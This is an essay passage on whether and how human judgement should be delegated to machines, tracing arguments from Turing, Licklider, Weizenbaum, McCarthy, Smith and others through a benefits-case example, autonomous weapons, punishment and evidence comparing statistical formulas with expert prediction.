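# Delegating human judgement to machines, and whether technology should aim at superhuman capability

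## What is being delegated when a machine judges?

Delegating judgement to machines means letting a computer system settle questions that people used to settle by considering each case. Banks do this with loan applications, insurers with claims, and welfare agencies with decisions about who gets paid. People have long disagreed about what machines are for. Some think engineers should build machines as tools that support human judgement and leave the deciding to people. Others think machines may match or exceed people and decide in their place, and some add that a machine that decides better than people ought to do the deciding. The dispute also bears on research, because several companies now openly aim to build machines that outperform people at nearly everything, and whether that is a good aim depends partly on what anyone would want such machines to do.

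"Delegate" covers very different acts. A clerk can let software add up a column, and a ministry can let software choose its policy, but few arguments apply equally to both. An invented case, changed one step at a time, helps to distinguish what each hands over to the machine.

### One family's payments

A benefits officer has to decide whether to stop the payments to a mother and her two children. The benefit is for single parents on low incomes, and a parent who is "living with a partner" loses it. The children's father stays four nights a week and buys some of the food, but he keeps his own flat across town and gets his post there. The regulations don't specify how many nights a week count as living together, so the officer reads the file, perhaps rings the mother, and decides whether he is a partner living in the home.

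That conclusion is a judgement: she decides what to do where no agreed rule settles the matter, and the mother or a tribunal can ask her for her reasons. Adding up the family's income for the month, by contrast, is reckoning, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's term for calculation over data, however powerful. The mathematician Alan Turing described the purest kind of reckoning in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he explained digital computers to philosophers by comparing them to a human clerk who works from a book of rules and has "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". The benefits officer works from a book of rules too, but she also has to act when the rules don't settle a case.

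Now the office buys her a system that matches the father's name against payroll, tenancy and utility records and prints what it finds. She has handed over execution, meaning that the system carries out a search whose purpose she set. The system is a tool, because it informs or carries out a person's decision and does not set or pursue goals on its own initiative. Her use of it is augmentation, because she stays involved in the task and does more or better work with the machine. The search is still not quite neutral, since somebody chose which records it covers. If it includes shared addresses but leaves out the rent the father pays on his own flat, it will bias the file before she opens it.

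The next version adds an estimate of 0.83 for the probability that the father lives in the home, and recommends that the payments stop. The officer might treat this as one more piece of evidence, weigh it against the rest of the file and agree. Or she might defer to the system, adopting its conclusion because it is the system's, without judging the matter herself. Deference is often sensible (most people defer to a pharmacist about which medicines they can mix). But the two cases look the same to an observer, because she ticks the same box and signs the same form in both. The agency will also describe the system as advisory either way, so an observer can learn little from that description about who judged.

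Suppose next that the payments stop after fourteen days unless she steps in. This is delegation, because she or her agency has given the machine the task of deciding while keeping some authority over the result. It is hard to tell from the design how much authority that is. If 400 stop notices reach her in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, so she can call few of the mothers.

Then the agency takes her out of the process. The system stops the payments itself, and no person looks at the file unless the family appeals. This is automation, the use of a machine to do a task in place of a person. It is still delegation, because the agency can hear appeals, change the system or switch it off. The machine now makes the decision and carries it out, but it is less clear whether it also exercises judgement. It reached a conclusion where the rules ran out, which meets half of the definition.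 The other half concerns reasons, and "0.83" is a poor answer if the mother asks for one. One could say that the machine judged, or that nobody did and a calculation has replaced judgement. The second view is close to the complaint of Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who argued in 1976 that people should keep some decisions from computers however skilful the computers become.

Up to this point a person at the agency has fixed the score at which payments stop. That score holds more than it seems to. Let *p* be the probability that the father lives in the home, *W* the harm of wrongly stopping an entitled family's payments, and *O* the harm of paying a family that is not entitled. Stopping the payments carries an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*W*. Continuing them carries an expected harm of *pO*. Stopping is the less harmful choice only when

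*p* > *W* / (*W* + *O*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and a family with a score of 0.83 loses its income. If a wrongful stop is nine times as bad as a wrongful payment, the threshold is 0.9, and the same family keeps its income. The ratio of *W* to *O* reflects a judgement about what the benefit is for and whom it should protect, and no amount of payroll data can determine it.

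In the last arrangement the agency hands over that choice as well. It tells the system to reduce waste, for example, and leaves it to work out what counts as a household and which error matters more. The agency has given up authority over ends, which is the authority to decide what the activity is for and what counts as doing it well. Agencies can do this without noticing. An engineer who keeps the software's default threshold of 0.5 has in effect decided that the two errors are equally bad, though perhaps nobody at the agency ever believed that.

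Execution, decision and authority over ends can be delegated separately. A parliament could let a machine decide every benefits case and still vote each year on how much worse it is to cut off an entitled family than to overpay another. Officers could also decide every case themselves, using criteria that optimisation software produced. Those officers may have less say over what happens to families than the parliament does.

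### Capability and autonomy

None of this depended on how capable the machine was. The fully automated system might be a large neural network, or it might be a single line of code that stops the payments whenever a second adult receives post at the address. Even software that simple can determine whether a family has an income. A modern chess engine beats every human player, but it makes no decisions for anyone, because a player at home is free to ignore it.

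Capability, then, is how well a system performs, and autonomy is how much it does without a person directing or approving it. An agent is a system with a good deal of autonomy of one sort, in that it chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal with little or no human direction. If the agency asked for a list of wrongful payments, and the system decided by itself to query the father's bank, write to his landlord and book a home visit, it would be acting as an agent. The single line of code is not an agent, even though it has the last word, because it chooses nothing. (The physicist Anthony Aguirre counts generality as a further separate property, besides autonomy and intelligence.)

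The distinction matters because arguments on both sides tend to blur it. "The system is more accurate than our officers, so it should decide" needs a further premise about who ought to decide, which accuracy does not supply. Nor does calling the system "only a simple rule" reassure the family whose case it decides.

Human-level capability is performance about equal to a competent person's, but the phrase means little unless we say whether it applies to one task or to most. Superhuman capability is performance better than the best people's. It is narrow if it holds in one domain and general if it holds in nearly all, and a system with general superhuman capability is a superintelligence. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson dislikes the phrase "human-level" because it suggests a single scale with people at the top. He points out in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that a pocket calculator from the 1970s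 already surpassed the cleverest human at multiplication, and that a chimpanzee surpasses people in short-term memory. He makes the same point about jobs. An AI system may read mammograms better than a radiologist, but an American catalogue of occupations lists twenty-six other tasks for radiologists, including comforting a worried patient and agreeing a care plan with other doctors.

Brynjolfsson doubts that machines usually reach human-level performance before they surpass it. Machines that detect X-rays or scan billions of web pages were superhuman from the start, at tasks people could never do, while ordinary human skills such as picking the ripest blueberry from a bush remained out of reach. A tool like this can exceed human ability and still leave every decision to its user. His examples of what machines cannot do come from 2022 and may stop being true, but his point about the order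 of progress does not depend on them.

### Two design goals

The goal of building machines that equal people and the goal of building machines that help them both have founding documents, and these are less opposed than later debates suggest. Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to discuss, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. At the end of the paper, he hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields".

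The imitation game in Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" tests what a machine can do. Nobody in the game delegates anything, and the paper doesn't propose that machines take over decisions from people. It is also an odd test for anyone aiming for superhuman capability, because the interrogator could identify a machine that performed too well. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the reply comes after about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred.

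Turing also saw that not every machine would be like the obedient clerk. He suggested building a simple "child" machine and educating it, and he expected that its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. Such a machine still reckons, in Smith's sense. But its makers lose the predictability that made the clerk so easy to trust, because they can no longer say in advance what the machine will do at each step.

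A decade later, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider set out a different aim in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He began with a time-and-motion study of his own working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, which meant finding information, converting it and plotting it. Once, he spent several hours on calculations to make six experiments comparable, then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He admitted that a study whose only subject was also the experimenter proved very little, but he based his division of labour on it. People would set goals, frame hypotheses, choose criteria, evaluate results and deal with the rare situations that no program covered. Computers would do the routine work in between, and might offer elementary evaluations of a proposed course of action.

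He distinguished this partnership from what he had already seen in large control systems of the 1950s, where engineers had aimed at full automation, fallen short and left human operators with whatever they could not automate. The people in such a system, he thought, "are there more to help than to be helped". The officer with 72 seconds for each notice is in much the same position, so including a person in the process is not enough to make it a partnership.

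Licklider did not think his division of labour would last. He found it "entirely possible" that machines would eventually outdo the brain in most of the functions people consider their own, and he was willing to concede the distant future to them. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years", so even that role might not last. His case for the human role rests on what computers did badly in 1960, so it weakens as computers improve and cannot justify keeping people in charge of goals permanently.

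In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) defined augmenting intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as they need to, and derive solutions. He wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person together with the artefacts, language and methods they use. In his fictional illustration, an architect designs a hillside house at a screen, with a computer that Engelbart calls a "clerk". The architect tries out a layout and asks for a view from the road. The clerk calculates that one window will throw glare onto the roadway between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it. Each change also goes into a growing structure of lists and specifications, which another architect or the client can later explore.

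Engelbart's aim differs from a plan to get better houses because it includes comprehension. A program that delivered an excellent design the architect could not follow would satisfy only part of his definition, which lists "better solutions" alongside "better comprehension" without ranking them. There was little need to rank them in 1962, since a computer could hardly produce the solution unless a person understood the problem. Much of the later dispute is about which to prefer when people cannot have both.

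The labels for the two goals came later. Brynjolfsson recounts that in a 2005 article the AI researcher Nils Nilsson contrasted "strong AI", the pursuit of human-level machines, with "weak AI", which seeks to "build machines that help humans". Nilsson favoured strong AI. He called for a focused effort to build human-level machines and accepted that they could automate most paid work. In lecture slides, he set an "Employment" test beside the Turing test and listed occupations that included receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer. The employment test is more demanding in one way, because employers need more than five minutes of plausible conversation. It also shifts the question from whether machines are intelligent to whether they can replace workers. Brynjolfsson, who worries about how replacement affects workers' bargaining power, uses the terms "automation" and "augmentation"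 instead.

Philosophers also use the terms "weak AI" and "strong AI" for a different distinction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* defines weak AI as the view that machines can act intelligently, and strong AI as the view that such action can be real intelligence. Even if a machine could do every job on Nilsson's list, it would still be an open question whether its actions were real intelligence.

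Some machines built to help people also came to make decisions for them. Nilsson (2010) describes "smart tools", programs that help physicians, engineers and business people with everyday tasks and "sometimes automate" them. One of his examples is the electrocardiograph that prints a diagnosis with the trace. A cardiologist who reviewed one such device reported that, among 3,954 patients without pacemakers, two experts had to revise 7.8 per cent of its readings of heart rhythm, or roughly 300 people's. A doctor who reads the trace is using the machine as a tool, while a doctor who reads only the printed diagnosis is letting the same machine decide. The builder's intention therefore cannot determine whether a system augments or automates judgement, because that depends on how people use it.

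Turing's forecast has come true about a quarter of a century late. According to the survey article *Artificial general intelligence* (2026), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a pre-registered version of the three-player game in 2025, and interrogators took GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations. The interrogators were therefore right about 27 per cent of the time, where Turing had forecast up to 70. Language models can also pass university degree-level examinations without having attended the classes. Neither result is strong evidence about benefits decisions, because a five-minute chat is very different from a contested file, and examinations, unlike such cases, have marking schemes. But GPT-4.5 is already an old model in late 2026, and an objection to delegation is weak if it relies on machines being unable to do the work. It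 is safer to suppose that a machine could read the family's file, ask the mother the right questions and write a decision as well argued as the officer's, and then to ask what would be wrong with letting it do so.

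## Are there judgements that only people should make?

Someone might object to letting a machine decide the family's case, even if it handled the case as well as the officer, for either of two reasons. She might think the machine is not judging at all, because judging requires something it lacks. Or she might think it should not decide the case however well it judges. Engineers could in principle answer the first objection by building a better machine, but not the second. In practice the two objections are hard to separate, because most arguments that machines ought not to judge rely on a premise about what machines cannot do.

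### Weizenbaum's refusal

Weizenbaum came to the question through ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It held typed conversations by spotting keywords and rewording the user's sentences as replies. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. If a user complained about "everybody", the program might ask who in particular she was thinking of. He chose therapy because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world without seeming odd. *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on ELIZA and its descendants, recounts that he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program and confided in it.

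In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might even get some of them right. He still held that computers "ought not be given such tasks", even if their answers were correct, because they would reach those answers "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

He built the case on a contrast between deciding and choosing. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, deciding is a computation that someone could program. Choosing is the product of judgement, which can take in emotions and can compare apples with oranges without first turning both into numbers. (Ordinary English doesn't mark this difference, and most people would say that the benefits officer decides.)

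The point about numbers is weaker than it looks. An officer might stop payments when she is 85 per cent sure that the father lives in the home, but continue them when she is 80 per cent sure. She would then be treating a wrongful stop as between four and six times as bad as a wrongful payment, even if she had never thought of a ratio, and an observer could work out the ratio and program it. A fixed formula cannot change the ratio when the mother mentions something that nobody thought to include. A language model perhaps can, so this part of the contrast depends on which machine we have in mind.

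The political philosopher Hannah Arendt gave Weizenbaum the idea that calculation was crowding out judgement. Her 1971 essay on the Pentagon Papers, the leaked secret history of American policy in Vietnam, described officials who attached percentages to the risks and returns of military action. She concluded that they "did not judge; they calculated". Arendt thought that no law determines in advance what people will do, so the officials' figures gave them a confidence that nothing in Vietnam supported. She was drawing on Kant, who had distinguished between applying a known rule to a case and judging a case whose rule has yet to be found.

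The officials Arendt described were all human, which complicates using her work to argue against delegating judgement to machines. If people can calculate in cases that call for judgement, putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee that they will exercise any.

John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and wrote the best-known hostile review of Weizenbaum's book, thought the whole diagnosis was mistaken. McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, preferred to blame the assumptions rather than rationality when the Defense Department puts wrong assumptions into a program and gets wrong answers. That is fair where better assumptions were available. Arendt's complaint also covers cases where nobody could have known the probability and the mistake was to assign one at all. McCarthy could call that another wrong assumption, but it is an assumption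 about when to calculate, which someone has to judge.

### Two kinds of forbidden task

Weizenbaum objected to two kinds of computer application. He called applications "obscene" if they attack life itself, such as coupling an animal's brain to a computer, or if they substitute a machine for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". He also wanted people to avoid applications with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee, or at least to think very hard about them. His example was automatic speech recognition, which he expected governments to use for eavesdropping. This second objection is a general case for caution and has little to do with judgement. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, pointed out that it would rule out almost any interesting research on energy, communication or transport.

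Bruce Buchanan was a computer scientist at Stanford, and he did Weizenbaum the service of setting out the main argument as premises and a conclusion. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience language cannot describe.
3. Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy with them.

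Buchanan doubted the first premise as it stands, because people sometimes want to be treated as anonymous, for example when they vote. He also noticed that, taken to its conclusion, the argument would favour even the worst human decision-maker over the best program anyone could ever write. The premises also don't support the conclusion unless anyone judged without full understanding is thereby treated as less than a whole person. But no official fully understands a stranger, and an officer with 72 seconds for each file makes little effort to. It is more plausible to require that the decider be capable of understanding the person and make some effort to do so, but many human offices would fail that requirement along with the machines.

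Buchanan would have accepted less than a ban. He thought a competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override them. He also thought a program becomes less dangerous when people can follow its reasoning and question its assumptions. This is a reasonable description of a tool, but such oversight only works where the manager has time to exercise it.

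Weizenbaum defended the second premise more subtly than Buchanan did. Replying to McCarthy's review, Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, said he had put no bound on how intelligent a computer could become. He claimed that a computer gets its knowledge from a different sort of experience, so its intelligence must remain alien to ours across a certain range of human affairs. McCarthy answered that people who are both deaf and blind experience the world very differently, yet develop views of it surprisingly similar to everyone else's. This is a good reply, but deaf-blind people have still had parents, have been hungry, and know that they will die. Their case shows that a person can do without two of the main senses, but it leaves open whether anyone could do without the rest of human experience. Language models make that question more pressing, because they have learned from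 a vast written record of human lives without living one.

The two men also argued about psychotherapy by machine, to which Weizenbaum had a separate objection. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects, and he doubted that the result was a cure. Lobotomy "cures" some disorders too, he observed. McCarthy thought it clearer to say that lobotomy doesn't cure people, because it destroys essential parts of their personalities. McCarthy had no program to recommend and considered the work premature, but he asked what could be immoral about trying if the developers took the usual medical precautions in testing for efficacy and side effects.

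Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues (2025) later ran such a test in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They gave about half of 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders a therapy chatbot for four weeks, and these users' symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. The users also reported a bond with the chatbot similar to the one patients report with human therapists. These results count somewhat against Weizenbaum's claim that machine therapy *necessarily* makes patients see themselves as objects, but they don't refute it, because the trial measured symptoms and rapport, not self-image. He had watched people confide in ELIZA and might have taken the bond itself as a bad sign.

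McCarthy's review was bad-tempered and in places unfair, and his remarks about the "new left" and MIT politics were beside the point. In his draft, McCarthy (1976) listed as one of the book's main claims that science had led people to a wrong view of life, whereas Weizenbaum objected to treating science as the only legitimate view. But McCarthy was right that the book is hard to pin down, because it makes extreme statements and then contradicts them. Some readers sympathetic to the book agreed with him about its tone. Benjamin Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, found important concerns behind its "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations".

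McCarthy's best question was what "obscene" meant, and how a graduate student in AI could be sure of not being guilty of it. He added that when a group attaches great importance to a vague statement, would-be priests gather to interpret it. Any rule that "only people should judge" carries the same danger, because it gives power to whoever applies it unless its supporters can say which judgements it covers and why.

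By the 1980s, McCarthy and Weizenbaum had reached a stalemate over what machines could do. McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, placed no limit on machines' eventual understanding of people and thought a program might one day know more about humans than humans do, as humans know more about dogs than dogs do. He admitted that this was only an opinion and compared the dispute to one about whether humanity will ever reach other galaxies. He also expected that if anyone trusted a program too much, events would soon correct the mistake. That is true of a bridge or a rocket, but a family that wrongly loses its benefit may go without, and then nobody at the agency learns of the mistake.

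### Commitment to the world

Brian Cantwell Smith made a much stronger argument that machines cannot judge in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a reckoning system works on representations without any grasp of what they represent, and that the people who build and use it supply the connection to the world. This argument did not depend on computers failing at particular tasks, since neural networks had by then beaten the best human players at Go. To judge, a system would have to understand that a record can differ from the thing it records, and care which of them is right. Smith took the complaint that computers don't "give a damn" from the philosopher John Haugeland. He claimed that no existing system could judge and that no known line of research led there, but he did not claim that no machine ever could.

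He argues, roughly, that to judge is to commit oneself to the world being a certain way, and to hold one's own thinking to account when the world turns out otherwise. In his view, nobody can be committed in this sense unless something matters to them. Nothing matters to a reckoning system, so he concludes that it does not judge, however good its answers are.

Suppose an electricity bill puts the father at the mother's address. A good officer knows that the bill is only evidence of where he lives, and she wonders whether the supplier has mixed up two accounts. Typical software of 2019 would have treated the bill as fact. Systems built on language models can now detect that the bill conflicts with his tenancy agreement, write to the supplier and revise their findings. From the outside, this looks a lot like holding one's thinking to account, so the part of Smith's case that an observer could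 check is considerably weaker than it was in 2019.

The part about caring is harder to assess. If the machine gets the case wrong, the family goes without money and the machine loses nothing. This may matter because caring makes people decide more carefully and look longer at unusual cases. If so, caring is a means to accuracy, and tests can show whether machines are as accurate without it. But a machine might make the same decisions as an officer who cares. Its indifference would then not make it less skilled, though we could still object because we want people with power over us to care what happens to us. In that case, Smith's thesis about what machines cannot do would have become a thesis about who ought to decide.

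Smith also worried that people who work alongside reckoning systems would come to expect only reckoning from one another. This worry applies however good the machines are, and Arendt's officials suggest that the same thing can happen without machines.

### Acting for the right reasons

*Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), by the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, discusses weapons that pick and attack targets without a person's approval. Other critics had predicted that such weapons would kill too many civilians, or that they would open a responsibility gap, leaving nobody to blame for a wrongful death. The three philosophers wanted an objection that technical progress could not remove, so they asked what would be wrong with a weapon that killed only the people a good soldier would kill.

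One of their answers was that nobody can write moral judgement down as a set of rules for a machine to follow. That has lost some of its force now that engineers train systems on examples. Their other answer goes deeper:

1. In grave matters such as killing, it is morally better that whoever acts does so for the right reasons, and not merely that the act be permissible.
2. Acting for a reason requires a mental life of a certain kind, with beliefs and desires, or at least the ability to recognise a consideration as a reason.
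3. Machines have no such mental life.
4. So a machine that kills, even permissibly, does not kill for the right reasons.
5. There is something wrong with giving such a task to an agent that won't act for the right reasons when another is available that will.
6. So there is something wrong with giving it to a machine.

They supported the first premise with the case of a racist soldier who longs to kill people of a certain ethnicity. When his country fights a just war against them, he enlists, obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets. Most of us would still rather not send him, even though he kills the same people that a decent soldier would have killed.

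A courtroom makes a good test because courts publish their reasons. Suppose a judge and a machine hear the same burglary case, and both impose eighteen months, citing the defendant's record and his remorse. Without the remorse, both would impose two years. If acting for a reason just means that the consideration reliably affects what one does, in the right direction and across many cases, the machine acted for the right reasons too. Premise 2 must therefore require more than that, and how much more is an unsettled question in the philosophy of mind. A future machine might meet that requirement, so the argument depends more on technology than it first appears to.

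The racist soldier is also an imperfect stand-in for a machine, because people are troubled by his hatred and a machine has none. Purves and his co-authors offer a closer match in a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by the harm he does. Reactions to him are less uniform. Many people would find him chilling but still prefer him to a warm-hearted soldier with poor aim.

People also accept some decisions that no one made for reasons about them. Schools with too many applicants sometimes allocate places by lottery, so there is no reason why one child is picked over another. Parents put up with this because the people who set up the lottery had good reasons for it. An agency might likewise have good reasons for handing its cases to a machine. But the comparison is limited, because lotteries suit cases where the claims are equal and there is nothing left to judge, whereas the benefits agency wants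 a decision that depends on what is true of this family.

Even if every premise holds, the argument from right reasons shows only that there is a reason against using the machine, not that people must make the judgement however great the benefits of delegating it. Purves and his co-authors accept that large enough benefits could outweigh that reason, for instance if the weapon spared many more civilians. The same goes for benefits decisions. If the machine made half as many wrongful stops as the officers (whether machines do judge better is a separate question), it would be odd for a mother to insist on an officer because of the officer's motives.

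### Killing and punishing

One argument for reserving some judgements for people appeals to the dignity of the person affected. Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines lack morality and mortality and should not have power over life and death. The underlying thought is that killing a person is permissible only if someone has weighed that person's life and found sufficient reason to end it. On this view, a machine that doesn't know what death is cannot weigh a life, so it treats the person as an object. The killing would be wrong because of how the person dies, even if the machine never made a mistake.

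The matching-verdict test poses a problem for the argument from dignity. Suppose a gunner and a machine fire at the same combatant on the same evidence. The gunner has four seconds and sees a shape on a screen. It is hard to believe that he weighed a life in that time, and the dead man could not have told whether the gunner or the machine had fired. Artillery crews kill people they never see. If dignity requires that someone consider each victim individually, much of modern warfare already violates it. If it doesn't, the objection to the machine needs another basis. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist and critic of these weapons, concluded in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019) that opponents should not rely on dignity alone.

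Punishment is a better case for the argument than war. Joel Feinberg's *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965) distinguishes punishments from mere penalties such as parking tickets. A punishment also expresses the community's condemnation to someone who can understand it and answer back. This explains why few people feel insulted when a camera fines them for speeding, while a prison sentence from the same camera would seem grotesque even if the length were right. A machine may produce the same eighteen-month sentence for a burglar as a judge would, but only the judge can condemn him on the community's behalf. A court could have a judge adopt sentences proposed by a machine, but she would have to endorse the condemnation herself, which she cannot do by signing 400 sentences a day.

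States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations in New York. The Secretary-General has urged governments to agree a binding treaty by 2026. The convention's expert group has been drafting elements of a possible agreement, and its mandate runs until a review conference scheduled for November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement.

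Much of the negotiation concerns which judgements must be left to people. In the 2025 draft, the chair asked for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Since 2012, American policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", wording that allows a commander to judge that launching a weapon is justified and then let the weapon find its own targets. Whether that satisfies the dignity argument depends on whether the judgement that matters is about the operation or about each person it kills. Heyns's reasoning suggests that it is the judgement about each person.

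### A religious case, and what it shares with secular ones

The Catholic encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026) discusses delegated decisions, as Pope Francis had at the G7 summit in June 2024. He told the leaders there that a machine makes a technical choice among possibilities, using set criteria or statistical inference, whereas human beings can also decide in their hearts. Weizenbaum drew the same distinction but used "decide" for machines and "choose" for people. Francis also said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

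Some of the Church's reasoning depends on a religious premise. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on AI and human intelligence, grounds human dignity in the belief that God created people in his image. Readers who don't share that belief can reach a similar view from Kant's principle that one must never treat a person merely as a means. They would still have to show that a correct decision by a machine violates this principle, which is the difficulty the gunner raised.

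Francis gave another reason that requires no theology. He discussed programs that estimate whether a prisoner will reoffend, which help judges decide whether the prisoner may serve a sentence at home. He said that people develop and can surprise us, and that a machine working from data about their past cannot take this into account. This is doubtful as a point about prediction, because judges can't foresee surprises either, and a well-made estimate already allows for the many people with bad records who never offend again.

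A judge who releases a prisoner despite a poor record may be doing more than predicting what he will do. She may be giving him a chance by trusting him, and some prisoners behave differently because someone has trusted them. Pardons are similar, and so are sentences if Feinberg is right that punishment expresses condemnation. In each case the verdict is partly an act by one person towards another, and reaching the same answer by other means doesn't perform that act.

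This is the most defensible basis for the claim that some judgements belong to people, and it reserves fairly few for them. It covers blaming, pardoning, trusting and perhaps killing, but not most of what banks and insurers decide. The benefits case falls in between. Whether the father lives in the home is a question of fact and classification, and the mother mainly wants it answered correctly. If the agency goes on to accuse her of fraud, it is blaming her, and she has a stronger claim that a person should make that judgement.

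The argument also assumes that machines are not members of the community who could blame or trust. It would fail for any future machine that was such a member. Even if only people can blame or trust, they can do it badly. A judge who blames a defendant out of prejudice, for example, wrongs the defendant.

### What people will accept

When psychologists first measured public opinion on machines making moral decisions, it was strongly negative. *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, 2018) reports nine studies covering driving, law, medicine and war. Participants disliked having a machine make the decision even when the outcome was good. Their aversion was associated with a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel, which is roughly the third premise of the argument from right reasons. Participants found the machine more acceptable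 when it only gave advice or was presented as more expert, but the aversion was hard to eliminate. Few participants at the time could have had a long conversation with a computer, so the numbers may no longer hold.

More recent work suggests that people's reactions depend on the role they think the machine has. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes making a moral decision from upholding one that somebody else has made. Its example is a clothing manufacturer that has committed to international standards against forced and child labour and needs someone to check its suppliers. The AI compares audit reports and supplier disclosures with those standards and records what it finds, but it does not decide whether forced labour is wrong. Across five studies, consumers rated an AI in this role more favourably than a human.

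To explain this result, Nyilasy and colleagues propose that people suspect human compliance officers of ulterior motives, since an officer may be under pressure from the sales department or may want to protect a career. A machine wants neither money nor status, so people infer that it has no reason to ignore violations. Much the same lack of an inner life that counted against machines in the 2018 result counts in their favour here. The two results are compatible if people want a mind when something has to be judged, but would rather do without one when they think there is only a rule to apply.

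Neither finding shows who ought to judge. People can object to a harmless practice or accept one that wrongs somebody, and the consumers who rate a company's compliance system are not the workers whose conditions it checks. The findings are relevant to legitimacy, however, because an authority will have trouble governing if people refuse to accept its decisions.

They also show how much people's acceptance depends on the word "compliance". The clothing firm has a rule against forced labour, but the rule may not say whether that includes locking dormitory doors at night, or charging a recruitment fee that takes a worker two years to repay. Someone has to judge that, just as someone has to judge whether four nights a week counts as living together. A firm that describes its system as merely checking the rules may get people to accept machine judgements that they would have refused if the firm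 had called them judgements.

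## Do machines judge better than people, and do people judge better with machines?

An agency that insists on human deciders when a machine would make fewer mistakes harms other people. Suppose officers wrongly stop the payments of 60 entitled families in every thousand, and a machine would wrongly stop 30. By keeping its officers, the agency leaves 30 more families in every thousand without money, though nobody can tell which of the 60 the machine would have spared. The strongest argument for delegation is that whoever has power over other people's lives has a duty to use the most accurate method available, unless a reason against it justifies the extra errors. Like most objections to machine judges, this argument is based on the interests of the people judged, so its opponents can't dismiss it as a mere concern for efficiency.

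Switching to the machine would still harm some families whom an officer would have treated correctly. If the machine and the officers would both get the same 20 families wrong, the switch spares 40 families and harms 10. Those 10 have a real complaint. The usual answer is that, before anyone knew how the cases would turn out, every family faced a lower risk under the machine. But that is true only if the machine's errors are spread fairly evenly. If most of them fall on families whose records two agencies have mixed up, those families may face a higher risk than before, even though the average risk has fallen.

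The argument also depends on being able to tell who was wrong. Judgement deals with matters that no agreed rule settles, but later events often show whether a judgement was right. A parole board has no rule for predicting whether a prisoner will break his parole, but two years later it can look up whether he did. Most of the evidence on who judges better comes from judgements of this kind.

### Formulas against experts

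Psychologists call a prediction clinical when a person weighs the facts of a case in their head, and statistical when a formula combines them. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the comparison back to a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. Burgess, a sociologist, took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as his age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

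In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after reading an eight-page form, looking at several sets of test scores and interviewing each student. An equation that used only an aptitude score and the student's high-school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed the evidence in a book in 1954. There were about twenty such studies by then, and on a corrected count the experts had not outperformed the formula in any of them. Grove and Meehl's own review covered 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula was clearly more accurate than the experts in 64 of them, about equally accurate in another 64, and clearly less accurate in 8. A clear difference meant a gap roughly as large as that between being right 50 per cent and 60 per cent of the time.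 In most of the studies the experts had all the information the formula used, and more. Experience and professional training made little difference. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), the full report of the same analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, put the formulas' average advantage at about 10 per cent.

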